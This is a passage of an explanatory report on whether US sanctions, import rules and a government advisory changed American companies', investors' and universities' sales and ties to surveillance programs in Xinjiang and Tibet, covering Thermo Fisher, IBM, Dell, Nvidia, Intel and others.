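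The investment rules have changed more. Since January 2, 2025, a Treasury rule has prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems intended for mass surveillance. The rule applies even if the company is not on any list, and it covers the private deals that venture capital funds make, which the NS-CMIC ban leaves out. Investors are responsible for what they know or could have found out through a reasonable inquiry. But the rule exempts publicly traded securities, so buying shares in the camera maker described above, which is not on any list, is still legal. A venture fund that invests in a private company doing the same work with AI could be breaking the law.

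### Why importers face stricter rules

Under the UFLPA, goods from Xinjiang or a listed company are presumed to be made with forced labor. To get them released, an importer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that its supply chain is free of forced labor, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026). What the importer knew is irrelevant at this stage. An exporter faces no comparable presumption when it sells a camera to an unlisted buyer, even one in Urumqi.

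The government also enforces the import law, and has stopped more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion over alleged forced labor, according to Department of Homeland Security figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). The department's *Notice Regarding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026) adds 43 entities, announced on July 31, and brings the list from 144 to 187. One of them, Hunan Aihua, is among China's largest makers of capacitors, a component of most electronic devices. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation of forced labor "nothing but a lie".

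Knowledge matters again if the government wants to punish someone. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) reported a department official's warning that those who "knowingly import goods produced with forced labor" would face prosecution.

None of this restricts what Americans sell to the listed companies. An American manufacturer can still sell machinery to Hunan Aihua, for example, unless a separate export control or sanction applies.

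## What did companies, investors and researchers change?

Because export law left many sales legal, much depended on what suppliers chose to do. American companies sold less surveillance technology to China after 2019, but most of the changes that can be clearly dated either came before the advisory or followed a binding rule. Chinese manufacturers supplied much of what American companies no longer sold, and some American parts still reached the police through distributors.

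### Thermo Fisher's DNA products

Thermo Fisher, which had supplied the Xinjiang police with DNA sequencers, is the best-documented case. When Human Rights Watch wrote to the company in 2017, it replied that it could not monitor the use of all its products. Wang, a China specialist at Human Rights Watch, and Moreau, a Belgian bioinformatics professor, write that the company took no apparent action at the time (2024). In February 2019, more than a year before the first advisory, Thermo Fisher announced that it would stop selling human identification technology in Xinjiang. The announcement followed questions from Congress and a *New York Times* exposé. The company attributed the decision to "fact-specific assessments", according to Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher’s Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019).

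In June 2021 the *New York Times* found that the Xinjiang police were still buying equipment made by Thermo Fisher, which had halted sales in the region in 2019, and by another American company. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* dates the end of Thermo Fisher's Xinjiang sales to 2021, without explaining the two-year difference. Perhaps the company ended its remaining sales that year. That would place the end close to the second advisory, but also close to the newspaper's report.

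Researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto then estimated that police in Tibet had collected between 900,000 and 1.2 million DNA samples since 2016, from a quarter to a third of the population. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022), a US body that monitors human rights in the country, asked Thermo Fisher how its kits had reached the Tibetan police and whether the company would consider ending all sales in China. The commission's letter does not mention the advisory, even though the agencies had added genetic collection equipment to their list of risky goods the year before.

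Thermo Fisher said in January 2023 that it was confident the Tibetan police were using its products for "police casework and forensics", according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). A few months later it decided to stop selling them there. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet* (2024), it attributed the decision only to "a number of factors". Students for Free Tibet, one of the groups that had campaigned for the halt, says on its page *ThermoFisher* that the commitment also covers sales to third parties.

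Thermo Fisher still sells to police elsewhere in China and promoted its kits at a police trade show in 2025. Until the Associated Press (AP) contacted it that August, its website described the kits as "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The company told the AP that the kits cannot distinguish between specific ethnic groups. That may well be true, but police who already know whom they are sampling do not need a kit that detects ethnicity. Wang and Moreau argue that halting sales region by region cannot work, because mass DNA collection is a national program. They want the company to commission independent audits of all its Chinese clients and publish the results.

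### IBM, Dell and the makers of hard drives

In September 2025, the AP published the broadest account of American sales, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). It drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, classified government blueprints, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. The investigation concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years. It also found that the flow of American technology "slowed considerably starting in 2019", after outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. It gives no yearly sales totals, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

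A 2022 study by the security research company Recorded Future seems to contradict this. It found that transfers of American technology to the Chinese police, especially of DNA equipment, were becoming more regular, according to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* (2022). Both findings could be right if American companies made fewer large deals of their own while Chinese resellers kept supplying the police.

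IBM told the AP that it cut ties in 2014 with Landasoft, a Chinese firm that had sold IBM's i2 police analysis software. It said it had prohibited sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and had suspended relations with the defense contractor Huadi in 2019. But leaked emails show IBM's agents selling i2 to the Xinjiang police during the 2010s. IBM says it has no record of such sales.

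Landasoft had copied i2, and Kang reports that the copy powered the IJOP, the platform that flagged people for detention. Human Rights Watch had named a different company as the platform's supplier. One company may have held the contract while the other wrote the software. IBM could refuse further sales, but the police still had the copied software.

Dell's record is less consistent with the advisory. In 2019 it hosted an industry summit in Urumqi and advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition" for the Chinese police, made with Yitu, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List that October. As late as 2022, Dell and VMware, a software company it used to own, also sold cloud software and storage devices to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, and to bodies that supplied the police with data. By then both versions of the advisory had warned against such dealings. Dell told the Associated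 Press that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export controls, which is narrower than checking for harm to people.

Hard drive makers also kept selling. Police bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital drives in early to mid-2022, some specialized for surveillance, according to Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*. That year Seagate advertised drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that help police "control key persons", the official term for people on a watch list. It was still promoting drives to Chinese police in 2025. Western Digital publicized its partnership with the camera maker Uniview at a police trade fair in 2024, months before the United States sanctioned Uniview.

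Most of the companies that answered the AP said they followed export controls or other relevant laws. That may be accurate, but they did not say whether anyone had checked what the buyers would do with the equipment. Oracle and Broadcom, which now owns VMware, did not comment on the record.

### Intel and Nvidia chips

Chipmakers provide the clearest evidence that binding rules changed what companies did. Intel and Nvidia worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, and stopped when the United States imposed sanctions. They kept working with smaller companies that were not sanctioned. In 2022 Nvidia advertised that Watrix, which makes gait recognition systems, and GEOAI, which makes patrol drones, had used its chips. Nvidia says those relationships have ended. Intel partnered with Hisign, a fingerprint company that sold to the Xinjiang police, and Chinese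 media still described Hisign as a partner in 2024. Intel says it has had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024.

However, ending a partnership does not keep a company's chips out of surveillance cameras. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a contract that the surveillance research publication IPVM uncovered nearly four years after the export ban on Hikvision. Nvidia said it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". This statement does not explain how the company chose and checked its distributors.

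Demand for American technology has continued. *Data Centers, Global Technology, and China's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Uyghur Region*, published in May 2026 by the Washington research group C4ADS, finds that data centers in Xinjiang are still required to be compatible with American technology. In *Jensen Huang's Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs*, Kashgar Times (2026), a newsletter that campaigns on behalf of Uyghurs, reports that Nvidia's chief executive testified to the House behind closed doors on December 1, 2026, and denied personally knowing about the camps. The newsletter says Nvidia's own filings on forced labor contradict him. The filings show that the company knew of the issue, but they cannot establish what he personally knew.

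### The government's own part in the sales

The Commerce Department, one of the agencies that issued the advisory, had helped create the trade. Burke, Kang and Tau (2025), in *The U.S. keeps warning about China’s surveillence tech threat*, found that its export promotion service had spent more than a decade introducing American sellers to Chinese security agencies. In 2007 the department ran a $35 webinar on selling to China's security market. In 2010, a year after the Urumqi riots, the US ambassador led a mission to Xinjiang to promote American business. The department later dropped references to working with the Chinese police from its annual reports for industry, though sales continued at a slower pace.

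Industry lobbying was one reason the rules did not go further. In the year before the AP's follow-up, lawmakers tried four times to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted AI chips through American cloud services, and failed each time. More than 100 lobbyists had tried to influence the proposals. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia argues that bans only help its foreign competitors.

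Former officials also had a practical objection. Kevin Wolf, who drafted an unsuccessful rule on surveillance exports in 2016, told Burke and colleagues that 99 percent of the applications of cameras, software and face recognition are "perfectly benign". He said a ban on every camera that can read a face would "blow up international trade". This is a good argument against controls on whole classes of products, but it is weaker when the buyer is a police force. After the September investigation, lawmakers from both parties called on American companies to stop such sales, and Senator Josh Hawley told the Associated Press that he wanted to summon the companies before Congress.

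### Who supplies the Xinjiang police now?

By the time American sales slowed, China had a large surveillance industry of its own. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS report on procurement in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, finds that police bureaus are the main buyers and rely largely on domestic distributors, especially the three biggest Chinese telecommunications companies. It also finds that sanctioned companies such as Hikvision and Uniview are still major manufacturers of the equipment.

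The study covers 346,298 records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Of these, 112,077 are from the Xinjiang government and another 21,572 are from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that runs farms, companies and cities in the region. C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data". It flagged only contracts that contained at least two of the terms, because a single term might appear in an order for school computers.

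*The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that C4ADS flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang. Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology was the leading supplier with 14, followed by China Mobile's regional branch with 10 and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. Together, these three account for just over 8 percent of the flagged contracts, which makes the market hard to cut off by listing companies one at a time.

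In Xinjiang, police bureaus are the named buyer in only 55 of the 368, or about 15 percent, which is much lower than the phrase "primary procurers" in the report's summary suggests. They could still be the largest single group of buyers, or other public bodies may be buying systems that the police use. C4ADS also acknowledges that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites.

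Foreign companies remain in the supply chain. In the report's most specific example, a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying the Hong Kong police with fingerprint and palm print systems. Kondi concludes that sanctions on named manufacturers become less effective as Chinese capacity grows, and recommends measures aimed at distributors and end users.

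### Investors

Investors acted mainly when the law required them to. In November 2020 President Trump banned Americans from buying the securities of companies that his administration linked to the Chinese military, including Hikvision. Within weeks, the index providers FTSE Russell and MSCI announced that they would remove Hikvision from their indexes, which obliged funds tracking those indexes to sell its shares. In December 2021 the Treasury put the face recognition company SenseTime on the NS-CMIC List just before its shares were due to start trading in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the offering, relaunched it without American buyers and still raised about $740 million.

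Venture capital firms were slower to change. In February 2024 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that five American firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, including about $1.9 billion in AI. Megvii and SenseTime were among the recipients. Two of the five firms, Sequoia and GGV, had announced in 2023 that they would separate from their Chinese businesses, while Washington was preparing limits on such investment. Sequoia cited the growing complexity of running a decentralized global firm. Such a separation stops some new American investment but does not withdraw money a fund has already invested.

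The same committee reported in April 2024 that index providers and asset managers had channeled about $6.5 billion to 63 Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted or flagged, though many of these were not surveillance firms. Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang Security Expo Reflects the Limits of U.S. Sanctions* found that nearly a third of the participants analyzed at a 2024 security fair in Xinjiang still had international connections, especially to the United States. The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which is under US sanctions, supports the fair.

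### Universities and journals

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research agreement with iFlytek in February 2020, four months after Commerce listed the company and five months before the first advisory. Other collaborations continued after the advisory. In 2021, researchers from IBM and the US Army co-wrote a study on AI video with a Chinese police researcher who worked at a sanctioned company. The Army told the Associated Press that the police researcher had joined only after its own scientist had finished.

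Journals acted on concerns about research ethics. In 2019 a group of scientists asked the publisher Wiley to retract a paper on software that distinguished Uyghur faces from Tibetan and Korean ones. Wiley declined at the time, saying the paper concerned a technology and not its application. In February 2024 another Wiley journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, retracted 18 papers that used DNA from people in China, including ethnic minorities. Moreau had raised concerns about them three years earlier. The journal said the consent documents did not match the research, which would have justified retraction without any government warning.

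### Pressure from China

Companies that followed the advisory also risked legal trouble in China. In June 2021, a month before the second version of the advisory appeared, China adopted its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The law forbids organizations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organizations, and it allows the injured party to sue. A company that openly refused to do business with a Chinese police supplier because of US sanctions could be sued in a Chinese court.

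In December 2021, Intel faced an outcry in China over a letter telling its suppliers not to use labor, goods or services from Xinjiang. Intel had explained in the letter that several governments had imposed restrictions. It apologized on Chinese social media, saying that the letter was meant to comply with US law and did not express a position of its own. It later removed the reference to Xinjiang.

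In February 2025 China put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its "unreliable entity list", which lets the government restrict a company's trade and investment. China had accused PVH of boycotting Xinjiang cotton without a factual basis. Intel's letter and the PVH case both concerned what companies buy, but an exporter of cameras could reasonably expect similar treatment.

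China has also punished the people who supply the evidence. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions risks, along with its director of investigations and a former C4ADS researcher, over their work on Xinjiang. The sanctions make it harder for businesses to find out who their customers are, as the advisory asks them to do.

### Did the advisory cause any of these changes?

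No company in these cases publicly cited the advisory as its reason. Thermo Fisher cited assessments and unspecified factors, IBM dates its ban on police sales to 2015, and Intel told its suppliers about government restrictions. The effects of the binding measures are easier to trace. Hikvision, for example, acknowledged that the 2019 export restrictions had hurt its finances, according to Kharon's *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance*.

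The companies' silence is weak evidence, though, because after Intel's experience any business with Chinese customers had a reason not to say that it was acting on an American warning. Changes made after July 2020 that no binding rule required are more useful evidence. Thermo Fisher's withdrawal from Tibet is the best candidate, because the Xinjiang export listings did not cover the Tibetan police. But it came two years after the second advisory and within months of the congressional commission's letter, and Axios attributes it to criticism from rights groups and pressure from Congress. The sales by Dell and the hard drive makers in 2022 suggest that the advisory had little effect on those companies.

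The procurement data also cannot settle whether the advisory changed companies' behavior. C4ADS's Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, two months after the first advisory, so they offer no earlier period for comparison. They also contain only completed purchases, so they would not show whether an export manager had read the advisory and turned down a distributor in Urumqi.
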